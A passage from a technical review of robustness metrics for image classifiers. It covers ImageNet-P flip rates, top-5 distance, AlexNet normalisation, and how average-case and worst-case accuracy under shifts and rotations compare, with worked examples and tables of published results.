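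The noise sequences need a different rule because their frames don't form a progression. The first frame is the clean photograph, and each later frame is that photograph with a little fresh noise, so comparing neighbours would mean comparing two noisy copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each noisy frame with the clean one, replacing *f*(*x*ⱼ₋₁) by *f*(*x*₁) in the formula.

Some perturbations are harder than others, so they divide a network's flip probability by AlexNet's for the same perturbation:

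flip rate = FP(network) / FP(AlexNet).

The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the ten flip rates, and lower is better for both measures. Papers report both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

A flip rate is a model's flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's, and is easily mistaken for the probability itself. ResNet-50 has a flip rate of 44 for translation, where AlexNet's flip probability is 11.01 per cent, so ResNet-50's prediction changes at 0.44 × 11.01 ≈ 4.8 per cent of the one-pixel steps. Over 30 steps, that is about 1.5 flips per photograph, against 3.3 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's mFR is 58.0, but converting all ten of its flip rates back to probabilities gives an average of about 7.9 per cent.

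The 4.8 per cent figure is close to the 6.1 per cent that Azulay and Weiss measured for PyTorch's ResNet50 with one-pixel crop shifts, although they prepared their images differently.

Flip probabilities also depend on the size of the steps. If a classifier changes its answer exactly once while a picture turns through 30 degrees, its flip probability is 1/30 with steps of 1 degree but 1/60 with steps of half a degree. ResNet-50's flip probability is 11.3 per cent for scaling and 4.8 per cent for translation, but this may only mean that the scaling steps are larger. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability partly corrects for this because AlexNet classifies the same frames.

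### How close to a tie a flip must be

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* contains a simple proof that links flips to a network's scores. Let the margin γ be the difference between the highest and second-highest scores on the original image. For the prediction to change, a rival class has to catch up with the top class. The fall in the top class's score and the rise in the rival's score must therefore add up to at least γ. If Δ is the list of changes in all the scores, it follows that

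a flip is possible only if γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

For example, if the two highest scores are 5 and 3, the margin is 2. A small shift that changes the scores by ‖Δ‖ = 1 can't cause a flip, because it can reduce the margin by at most √2 ≈ 1.41.

In ImageNet-P, each photograph appears in more than 30 frames. If two classes stay nearly tied throughout a sequence, the prediction may flip back and forth many times, while a clear move from one class to another produces a single flip. A few images with near-ties can therefore account for a large part of the flip probability. Measuring the change in the network's confidence would reveal near-ties, but Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to use predicted probabilities because networks differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy.

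### Results for the four geometric perturbations

The table gives the published flip rates for translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. The numbers in brackets are flip probabilities per step, in per cent, calculated from the flip rates and AlexNet's values. SqueezeNet is a network designed to be small, and batch normalisation (BN) rescales the values inside a network during training.

| Network | mFR | Translate | Rotate | Tilt | Scale | Average of the four flip rates |
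|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 100 (11.0) | 100 (13.1) | 100 (7.1) | 100 (23.5) | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 112.6 | 101 (11.1) | 103 (13.5) | 109 (7.7) | 93 (21.9) | 101.5 |
| VGG-11 | 74.9 | 52 (5.7) | 64 (8.4) | 69 (4.9) | 59 (13.9) | 61 |
| VGG-19 | 66.9 | 41 (4.5) | 54 (7.1) | 60 (4.2) | 49 (11.5) | 51 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 65.1 | 45 (5.0) | 56 (7.3) | 56 (3.9) | 51 (12.0) | 52 |
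| ResNet-18 | 72.8 | 63 (6.9) | 66 (8.6) | 73 (5.1) | 66 (15.5) | 67 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | 44 (4.8) | 52 (6.8) | 57 (4.0) | 48 (11.3) | 50.25 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich give 15.6 per cent for ResNet-18 under scaling. The table's 15.5 differs because it comes from a rounded flip rate.

ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are almost equally stable under the four geometric perturbations, averaging 50.25 and 51, and VGG-19 is slightly better for translation. ResNet-50 has a clearly lower mFR, 58.0 against 66.9, mainly because it averages 63 on the six noise, blur, snow and brightness perturbations, where VGG-19 averages 77.3. These six account for 8.6 points of the difference in mFR, and the geometric ones for only 0.3.

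ResNet-18 and VGG-11 have similar error rates on ordinary ImageNet images (30.2 and 31.0 per cent). ResNet-18 has the better mFR (72.8 against 74.9), but VGG-11 has the lower flip rate for all four geometric perturbations. Someone who used mFR to choose between them for a moving camera would pick the wrong one.

### Changes further down the list

Some applications show the user several likely classes, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how much the list of the five highest-scoring classes changes. Let σ(*i*) be the rank in one frame's list that corresponds to rank *i* in the other's. Their formula for the distance between two lists simplifies to

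*d* = Σ (*i* = 1 to 5) | *i* − min(σ(*i*), 6) |.

The top-5 distance adds up the number of places that classes move between two ranked lists, ignoring any movement below sixth place. Swapping the top two classes gives a distance of 2, swapping the fifth and sixth gives 1, and reversing all five gives 12. The formula is not symmetric. If one list is the other with its top class removed and the rest moved up a place, the distance is 5 or 9, depending on which list comes first.

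As with the flip rate, the top-5 distance is the average distance between neighbouring frames divided by AlexNet's, and the mT5D is its mean over the ten perturbations. Noisy frames are again compared with the clean frame rather than with their neighbours. For ResNet-18 under scaling, the average distance before dividing is 3.6, against 4.48 for AlexNet.

On top-5 distance, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 have nearly the same mT5D (78.3 and 78.6), but over the four geometric perturbations ResNet-50 averages 71 and VGG-19 averages 64. Under these perturbations, ResNet-50's top prediction is about as stable as VGG-19's, but the rest of its top five changes more.

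The two measures also give different results for batch normalisation. Adding it to VGG-19 improved the mFR slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened the mT5D from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation made the network less robust to perturbations, which is true only of the mT5D.

### How AlexNet weights the average

Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives some perturbations more influence on the mFR than others. If a network's flip probability falls by one percentage point for tilt, its mFR falls by 1.42 points. The same improvement lowers the mFR by 0.91 points for translation and only 0.42 for scaling. Brightness has the most influence, at 2.04 points, because AlexNet's flip probability is lowest there, at 4.89 per cent.

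These weights can change which network looks better. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports flip rates for ten ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, and the table shows four of them. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered to fool the network. AugMix blends several altered versions of each photograph and penalises the network if its probabilities differ between the versions. NoisyMix also adds noise and blends pairs of images.

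| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary images | mFR | Translate | Rotate | Tilt | Scale | Average geometric flip rate | Average geometric flip probability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 58.0 | 44.2 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial | 63.9 | 33.3 | 25.7 | 31.3 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 4.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 37.6 | 26.9 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 4.4 |
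| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 28.5 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 3.4 |

The adversarially trained network is slightly more stable than the AugMix network by average flip rate, but less stable by average flip probability. The flip rate is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's, which gives more weight to tilt, where the adversarially trained network does better, and less to scaling, where AugMix does better. The differences are small, but the ranking depends on the choice of AlexNet as the reference.

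Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a reference network's flip rate to make easy and difficult perturbations comparable. They say any reference network would do for the similar score on ImageNet-C, their companion benchmark for accuracy on corrupted images. Later papers have treated the choice of reference as a convention. For example, *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) divides by AlexNet's result on ImageNet and by ResNet-18's on CIFAR-10, so its two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

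*RobustART* (2021), a benchmark that compares network designs and training methods, averages the flip probabilities directly, without dividing them. This also weights the perturbations, because those that cause many flips dominate the average. Erichson and colleagues apparently report undivided flip probabilities for CIFAR-10-P, a version of the benchmark with small images. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the two noise perturbations contribute 77 per cent of the total and the four geometric ones 9 per cent. Training with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another, raised the average over all ten perturbations from 9.4 to 14.3 per cent, even though the average over the four geometric ones fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0 per cent.

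Reporting flip probabilities for each perturbation separately avoids both problems. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) did this for the four geometric perturbations on versions of a ResNet-101. Its method, which blurs before subsampling, lowered the flip probability for rotation by 2.27 points compared with the unmodified network. It also lowered the flip probabilities for tilt and scaling, so the effect of blurring was not limited to shifts.

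### An error that lasts

A flip probability measures how often the prediction changes, so a lasting error can raise it less than a temporary one. The table shows four ways a classifier might behave over 31 frames (30 steps). "Two frames apart" compares each frame with the one two steps later, an option that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for researchers who want a harder test. "Compared with the first frame" applies their rule for noise sequences.

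| Behaviour | Frames with a wrong prediction | Neighbouring frames | Two frames apart | Compared with the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from frame 16 to the end | 52% | 3.3% | 6.9% | 53.3% |
| Wrong only in frame 16 | 3% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Wrong in every second frame | 48% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always wrong, always the same class | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When neighbouring frames are compared, a classifier that gets a single frame wrong in the middle of the sequence has twice the flip rate of one that is wrong for the whole second half. The first classifier's prediction changes twice, and the second's changes once. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect flickering, which users would notice, but it makes the flip rate a poor guide to how often a classifier is wrong.

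Comparing frames two steps apart counts a lasting change twice, but it can miss flickering completely. If a prediction alternates with each one-pixel shift, frames two steps apart always agree. Subsampling with a stride of 2 can produce this pattern, as in Zhang's example, where a one-pixel shift changed the output and a two-pixel shift restored the average. Real networks have several subsampling layers and rarely alternate so regularly, but the two-step result should still accompany the ordinary one, not replace it.

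Comparing every geometric frame with the first would count a change in prediction at each frame where it persists. For the first three classifiers in the table, this gives nearly the same percentage as the share of wrong frames, because their first prediction is correct. It would also make the test much more demanding, since the last frame of a translate sequence is shifted about 30 pixels from the original. The instance flip rate in *Same Answer, Different Representations* uses this kind of comparison.

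### Stable predictions that are wrong

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) notes that a robust model should have a mean flip rate (mFR) close to zero, but a classifier that gives every image the same label would also score zero.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a more realistic example. Its predictions are much steadier than the ordinary network's, with an mFR of 33.3 compared with 58.0, but they are more often wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary images is 12 points lower, and it classifies only 32.1 per cent of the corrupted images in ImageNet-C correctly, compared with 39.2 per cent for the ordinary network. Erichson and colleagues call the result surprising and conclude that no single metric can measure robustness.

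*Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations* (2022) scores a classifier by its accuracy minus its average flip percentage over rotations, shifts and changes of scale. It uses its own sequences, with rotations from −15 to 15 degrees in steps of 1 degree, shifts of up to 20 pixels in steps of 1 pixel, and scales from 0.4 to 1.15 in steps of 0.025. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an ordinary ResNet had an accuracy of 71.5 per cent and flip percentages of 12.94, 15.71 and 22.29, so it scored 71.5 − 16.98 = 54.52. A classifier that always gives the same answer would never flip, but it would score only 0.5 because its accuracy would be 0.5 per cent.

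This solves the problem of the constant classifier, but it gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of stability. That weighting is arbitrary, since halving the step size can halve the number of flips. Reporting the two numbers separately is clearer. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports the average accuracy over all ImageNet-P frames next to the mFR, which would reveal both a constant classifier and an error that persists across frames.

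A low flip rate can mislead in a larger system too. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) studies cascades, in which a small network classifies an image itself or passes it to a larger network when its confidence is low. It measures how often the decision to pass an image on flips along the sequences of CIFAR-10-P and CIFAR-100-P. The perturbations made this decision more stable, partly because the small network passed fewer images to the larger, better one, but accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10-P, the share of images passed on dropped from 50.5 per cent to between 34 and 39 per cent.

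### Training that resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's perturbations and ask researchers to state clearly if they have done so. They allow standard augmentation, including random cropping, although they acknowledge that cropping overlaps with translation. Banning cropping would exclude most ImageNet classifiers, since it is a standard part of their training. Allowing it means that the translate score partly measures how a network was trained.

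Training and test transformations overlap more in later work. AugMix and NoisyMix both train on images that have been rotated, translated and sheared, and both penalise the network when its output changes as a result. Their low geometric flip rates show that this training works for transformations like those it includes, but are weaker evidence of stability under unfamiliar ones.

Xie and colleagues used RandAugment, which applies random operations from a list of 14, and found that brightness, translation and rotation are both on that list and in ImageNet-P. They call this overlap small, but it includes two of ImageNet-P's four geometric perturbations, and RandAugment's shearing distorts images in a way similar to tilt. Their comparison network also used RandAugment, so the augmentation alone can't explain the improvement they report.

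Pixel attacks don't move the picture, yet the adversarially trained network's geometric flip rates are all lower than the ordinary network's. A network can therefore become more stable under movement without extra training on moved images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw a similar effect with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that others had already broken. It reduced the mean flip probability on Tiny ImageNet-P by 41 per cent relative to the original network.

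### Scores since 2019

The mFR fell quickly after the benchmark appeared. In the original paper, ResNeXt-101, a wider relative of ResNet, had the lowest mFR of the ordinary architectures, 43.2. According to the project's leaderboard, Zhang's blur filters lowered ResNet-50's mFR from 58.0 to 51.2 and its mT5D from 78.4 to 71.9.

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks pretrained on about a billion Instagram images and then trained on ImageNet. With the architecture unchanged, the pretraining lowered mFR from 46.1 to 38.8 and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 79.3 to 82.2 per cent. Three larger versions of the network lowered mFR further, to 32.7, 29.7 and 27.8, but their mT5D stayed about the same, at 53.7, 53.9 and 52.9. The extra size therefore made the top prediction steadier but did little to steady the rest of the top five.

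Xie and colleagues went further with Noisy Student, in which one network labels a large collection of photographs and a network of equal or larger size learns from those labels while seeing randomly altered copies. At 224 by 224 pixels, this training lowered the mFR of the same architecture from 27.2 to 14.2. At 299 by 299 pixels, the mFR fell from 23.7 to 12.2. The largest Instagram-trained network had an mFR of 27.8 on the smaller images, so the fair comparison is with 14.2 rather than the 12.2 used in their summary.

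These are averages over all ten perturbations, so they don't show how much of the gain was geometric. NoisyMix appears to have the lowest published flip rates for the individual geometric perturbations: 20.5 for translation, 24.5 for rotation, 27.7 for tilt and 26.3 for scaling. These correspond to flip probabilities of 2.3, 3.2, 2.0 and 6.2 per cent per step, about half those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Noisy Student probably did better still, since its mFR is much lower. Erichson and colleagues' table contains an error, since the ten flip rates for a network trained on stylised images average 41.6, but the printed mFR is 54.4. The flip rates in the NoisyMix row do match their printed average.

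ImageNet-P scores from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and there may be none for current classifiers. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the project last changed in August 2022. The ImageNet-P leaderboard in that copy has only three entries. AugMix is first at 37.4, and NoisyMix is not listed. ImageNet-C remains in use, for example in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), which still divides its error rates by AlexNet's.

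Researchers still count flips, usually on transformations they generate themselves. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), a study of ways to make vision transformers smaller without retraining, compares the prediction for each image before and after a rotation or a mirror reflection. For the full ViT-Base model, rotation changed 4.7 per cent of predictions and mirroring 1.1 per cent. The smaller models have a keep rate, which controls how much of the input they retain. Rotation changed 9.4 per cent of predictions at a keep rate of 0.5 and 45.3 per cent at 0.25. These figures are based on one transformed copy of each image, so they can't be compared with ImageNet-P's flip probabilities, which are measured over a sequence of small steps.

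## Average-case and worst-case measurements compared

Consistency and flip probability are average-case measurements, because they use transformations that were not chosen to fool the classifier. The distances that Manitest and ManiFool find are worst-case measurements, and Kanbak and colleagues found that the two kinds can rank networks differently. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran both kinds of test on the same networks with the same ranges of shifts and rotations.

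Their figures are accuracies, so a failure here means a wrong prediction, even if the prediction was already wrong before the image moved. They used three tests:

- For random accuracy, each image undergoes one random transformation from *T*, and the score is the share of images that the classifier gets right.
- For worst-of-*k* accuracy, each image undergoes *k* random transformations. It counts as correct only if the classifier is right on all of them.
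- For grid accuracy, the tester lays a regular grid over the ranges in *T* and tries every point. An image counts as correct only if the classifier is right at all of them.

Subtracting each accuracy from 100 gives the failure rate. Random accuracy is the same as worst-of-1 accuracy.

### Small shifts and rotations on three data sets

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. Their grid combined 31 angles, 2 degrees apart, with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 transformations. They filled the empty borders with black. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

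| Data set | Training | Original images | Random | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST | With random shifts and rotations | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | With random shifts and rotations | 90.02 | 90.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
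| ImageNet | With random shifts and rotations | 65.96 | 68.60 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls from 93 per cent to 61, 20 and 3 per cent as the test becomes stricter. Ten random tries per image expose most of the failures. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this worst-of-10 test needs 500,000 classifications, compared with nearly 39 million for the full grid. A gradient search was a poor substitute for the grid, since it lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy only to 63.12 per cent.

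Training on random shifts and rotations almost solved the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet it raised random accuracy by 5.2 points but grid accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 10 points. The network then classified transformed images more accurately than untouched ones, probably because it had seen so few untouched ones in training.

Engstrom and colleagues got much better results by drawing ten random transformations of each training image and training the network on the one with the highest loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. This worst-of-ten training took about six times as long. The resulting ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.14 per cent on original images, 73.19 under random transformations and 52.76 on the grid.

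Shifts and rotations can push part of the object out of the frame, but this can't be the main cause of low grid accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on photographs with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view, and the ordinary ImageNet network did even worse, with a grid accuracy of 15.38 per cent.

The rule for filling the border also affects measured accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black borders had a grid accuracy of 59.87 per cent when the test also used black, but 40.55 per cent when the test filled the border with a mirror image of the picture. In the same experiment, the ordinary network had a grid accuracy of 8.08 per cent with black borders, against 2.80 in the main results, although its random accuracies were nearly the same, at 60.76 and 60.93. A coarser grid in the border experiment would produce this pattern, because the number of grid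 points affects the worst case but hardly changes the average.

### Turning and moving at once

The grid figures above combine shifts with rotations, but Engstrom and colleagues also tested each alone. The ordinary MNIST network misclassified 10.2 per cent of the digits under at least one shift and 29.0 per cent under at least one rotation, which together make up at most 39.2 per cent of the digits. On the combined grid, it misclassified 74.0 per cent at one or more points. For more than a third of the digits, the network therefore failed only when a shift and a rotation were combined.

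*Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) traces part of this interaction to bilinear interpolation. If a bright pixel of value 1 lies between two dark neighbours of value 0, a rotation that moves its sampling point 0.3 pixels to the right lowers the interpolated value to 0.7. A shift that moves the sampling point 0.3 pixels to the left has the same effect. Adding the two drops predicts a value of 0.4, but when both transformations are applied, the movements cancel and the pixel stays at 1. The blur depends on the size of the total movement, which can't be worked out from the separate drops in value.

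Bounja and Sakat used this to predict which transformations would change a network's answer. In a search on CIFAR-10, transformations chosen from the joint effect changed 51 top-1 predictions, while those chosen from the separate effects changed 41. When they predicted whether a ConvNeXt-Tiny's top-1 prediction would change on 16,384 transformed copies of 256 photographs, the joint calculation was wrong on 10.23 per cent of the copies and the separate one on 11.97 per cent. The gain is modest, but it supports searching shifts and rotations together.

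### How the average limits the worst case

A simple inequality connects the two kinds of measurement. Suppose *T* contains *N* transformations, and let *p*(*x*) be the share of them on which the classifier fails for image *x*. The average failure rate *A* is the mean of *p*(*x*) over all images, and the worst-case failure rate *W* is the share of images with *p*(*x*) above zero. Then

*A* ≤ *W* ≤ min(1, *N* · *A*).

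For the left side, an image that never fails adds 0 to both the count used to compute *W* and the sum used to compute *A*. An image that fails on at least one transformation adds 1 to the count and at most 1 to the sum. For the right side, an image that fails on at least one of the *N* transformations has a *p*(*x*) of at least 1/*N*, so *N* times *p*(*x*) is at least 1, which is the amount the image adds to the count.

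The average-case and worst-case failure rates are equal if every image that fails under any transformation fails under all of them. They are furthest apart if each image that fails does so under exactly one. With 775 transformations, the worst-case rate can be up to 775 times the average-case rate, so an average-case rate of 0.13 per cent is compatible with every image failing under at least one transformation.

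The ratio *A*/*W* is more informative. It is the average share of transformations on which an image fails, counting only images that fail at least once. The table gives this ratio for Engstrom and colleagues' three ordinary networks and for two newer models, DINOv2 and Qwen. For the newer models, a failure is a changed answer. The DINOv2 figures come from Shifman and Weiss's shifts of up to one pixel, and the Qwen figures come from Rosenfeld and colleagues' eight sideways shifts.

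| Model | Transformations | Average failure rate *A* (per cent) | Worst-case failure rate *W* (per cent) | *A*/*W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Shifts and rotations | 5.8 | 74.0 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Shifts and rotations | 39.1 | 97.2 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Shifts and rotations | 36.6 | 68.6 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | One-pixel shifts | 2.40 | 6.55 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Sideways shifts | 6 | 17 | 0.35 |

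The first three ratios are approximate, since Engstrom and colleagues drew random transformations from the full ranges rather than from the grid. Even so, the MNIST network stands out, because a digit that fails somewhere does so on average on only about 8 per cent of the transformations. Its random accuracy can therefore be 94 per cent while its grid accuracy is 26 per cent. In Engstrom and colleagues' plot of these failures, about 10 per cent of the MNIST digits that the network recognised before transformation failed at a fifth or more of the grid points.

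Adding points to a grid or widening its ranges can move the average either way, but it can only raise *W* or leave it unchanged, because an image that fails at an old point still fails there. Worst-case accuracy on a grid is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy over the whole range. On ImageNet the grid's shifts are 12 pixels apart, so its unrotated images don't include the one-pixel shifts that changed predictions in Azulay and Weiss's test. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested some of its networks on 7,500 transformations and found accuracy only slightly lower than on its coarser grid.

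### Two classifiers that change places

The two measurements can rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 100 images, each under the same 100 transformations. Classifier 1 fails on ten images under every transformation and never fails on the other 90. Classifier 2 fails on every image, but under only five transformations per image. Classifier 1's average and worst-case failure rates are both 10 per cent. Classifier 2's average rate is 5 per cent and its worst-case rate is 100 per cent.

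An image survives *k* independent random draws if none of them is harmful, which happens with probability (1 − *p*(*x*))^*k*. For classifier 2, the failure rate is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

| Draws per image | Classifier 1 fails on | Classifier 2 fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.4% |

Classifier 2 is better with one or two draws and worse with three or more. The classifiers are the same in every row, and only the number of draws changes.

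Engstrom and colleagues' results show a reversal of this kind between an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was more accurate under random transformations (60.93 per cent against 58.33) and slightly more accurate under worst-of-10 (20.13 against 19.38), but less accurate on the full grid (2.80 against 6.02). Both grid scores are so low that neither network would be much use against a thorough search, but which one ranks higher still depends on the measurement reported.

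The worst-of-10 result also shows that failures are concentrated on some images. If every ImageNet photograph had the same 36.6 per cent chance of being misclassified on each draw, only 1.0 per cent would be classified correctly in all ten draws. In Engstrom and colleagues' test, 47.8 per cent were. The ordinary ResNet-50 must therefore rarely fail on many photographs and often fail on others. On MNIST, an equal chance of failure for every digit would leave 55.2 per cent correct in all ten draws, but the measured figure was 73.3 per cent.

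The spread of failures also affects how well voting works as a defence. Engstrom and colleagues tried a version that takes little computation: it classifies several randomly shifted and rotated copies of the incoming image and returns the most common answer. A vote among ten random copies would be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 images for classifier 2, but would change nothing for classifier 1. On the ordinary ResNet-50, voting raised grid accuracy from 31.42 to 40.21 per cent and lowered accuracy on original images from 75.96 to 73.19 per cent.

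On the ordinary MNIST network, voting lowered grid accuracy from 26.02 to 18.80 per cent, although the network misclassifies digits under only a small share of transformations. A likely reason is that these transformations lie close together at the edge of the allowed range. If a digit has already been turned by 30 degrees, voting adds turns of up to 15 degrees, so some of the copies used in the vote are at 45 degrees. The share *p*(*x*) does not reflect where the harmful transformations lie.

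### Both kinds of figure for one family of transformers

In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry published average-case and worst-case figures for newer networks than those in Engstrom and colleagues' study. They tested versions of XCiT, a vision transformer with some convolutional layers, in the sizes Nano and Small. One version uses adaptive polyphase sampling, and another removes aliasing throughout the network. The average-case measure, consistency, is the share of images whose prediction stays the same after one random cyclic shift. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all 169 cyclic shifts in a grid.

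| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel grid | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| XCiT-Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
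| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The unmodified XCiT-Nano and its alias-free version are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their worst-case accuracies differ by 19 points. The unmodified XCiT-Small is much more accurate but still loses 11 points in the worst case.

Worst-case accuracy can be subtracted from ordinary accuracy because the grid includes the zero shift, so every image that is classified correctly across the whole grid is also correct when unmoved. For XCiT-Nano, the difference is 70.4 − 50.9 = 19.5, which is the percentage of images that the model gets right when unmoved and wrong after some shift of up to six pixels. The 32.8-point difference between the model's consistency (83.7) and its worst-case accuracy (50.9) is not meaningful, because a changed prediction counts against consistency and a wrong one counts against accuracy.

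Those images also limit the worst-case rate of changed predictions, which is the proper measure to compare with consistency. A prediction that goes from right to wrong has changed, so the rate is at least 19.5 per cent. Predictions never change for the 50.9 per cent of images that are always right, so the rate is at most 49.1 per cent. The exact rate depends on how often the network moves from one wrong answer to another, which neither accuracy figure measures. The average rate of change is 16.3 per cent, but comparing it with the worst-case rate assumes that the random shifts came from the same range as the grid.

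The unmodified XCiT-Nano scores higher on the half-pixel grid (52.9) than on the whole-pixel grid (50.9) because the half-pixel grid covers a smaller area. Both grids have 13 positions along each axis, so the whole-pixel grid reaches 6 pixels from the original position and the half-pixel grid only 3. Adding shifts to a grid can't lower the failure rate, but that rule doesn't apply here because neither grid contains the other. They share 49 shifts, and each has 120 that the other lacks. A half-pixel grid that reached 6 pixels would have 25 × 25 = 625 shifts and contain both grids, so XCiT-Nano's accuracy on it could not be higher than 50.9.

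The adaptive-sampling network also gives the same answer for any two positions that differ by whole pixels. The 169 half-pixel shifts therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether the horizontal and vertical shifts are whole or half-integer numbers of pixels. Its score of 62.9 is in effect the worst case over four shifts, while the unmodified network's score is the worst case over 169. Michaeli and Soudry expect the adaptive network to lose more accuracy under shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

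On the whole-pixel grid, the same network's worst-case accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, 68.4 per cent. The network therefore classifies each image either always correctly or always incorrectly, as classifier 1 does.

### Allowing a small share of failures

Worst-of-*k* moves from the average case towards the worst case as *k* grows. Another way to get a measure in between is to ignore a small share of failures for each image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call a classifier probabilistically robust on an image if it is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of the perturbations, where ρ is a tolerance the tester chooses. Their quantile accuracy is the share of images that pass:

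quantile accuracy at ρ = the share of images with *p*(*x*) ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0 on a finite set, quantile accuracy is the ordinary worst-case accuracy. The tolerance ρ is easy to interpret, but a small change in it can change the score sharply. In the example, classifier 2 fails on exactly 5 per cent of the transformations for every image, so its quantile accuracy is 100 per cent at ρ = 0.05 and zero at ρ = 0.04. Classifier 1 scores 90 per cent at both.

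Robey and colleagues tested pixel noise, not shifts or rotations. Each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They compared several training methods, including ordinary training, adversarial training and their own.

| Training | Original images | Random noise | Quantile, ρ = 0.1 | Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
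| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The ordinary network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one at a tolerance of 5 per cent but less accurate at 1 per cent. The network trained by the paper's own method is the most accurate at all three tolerances but the least accurate under attack, so high quantile accuracy does not protect a network against an attacker who searches for the remaining failures.

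Their method trains on the conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance. For each image, it is the average loss over the fraction ρ of perturbations with the highest loss. It can also be used for evaluation, and it does not jump abruptly when the share of failures crosses the tolerance. In the example with ρ = 0.10, classifier 2 fails on five of the ten worst transformations for each image, so its conditional failure rate is 50 per cent, although its quantile accuracy at the same tolerance is 100 per cent.

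Robey and colleagues also explain why a small tolerance can make such a difference. They study two classes whose examples form bell-shaped clouds in a space of *d* dimensions. For any tolerance ρ above zero, the accuracy that the best linear classifier loses by being robust shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, while for ρ = 0 it doesn't shrink. Harmful perturbations take up only a tiny part of a high-dimensional space.

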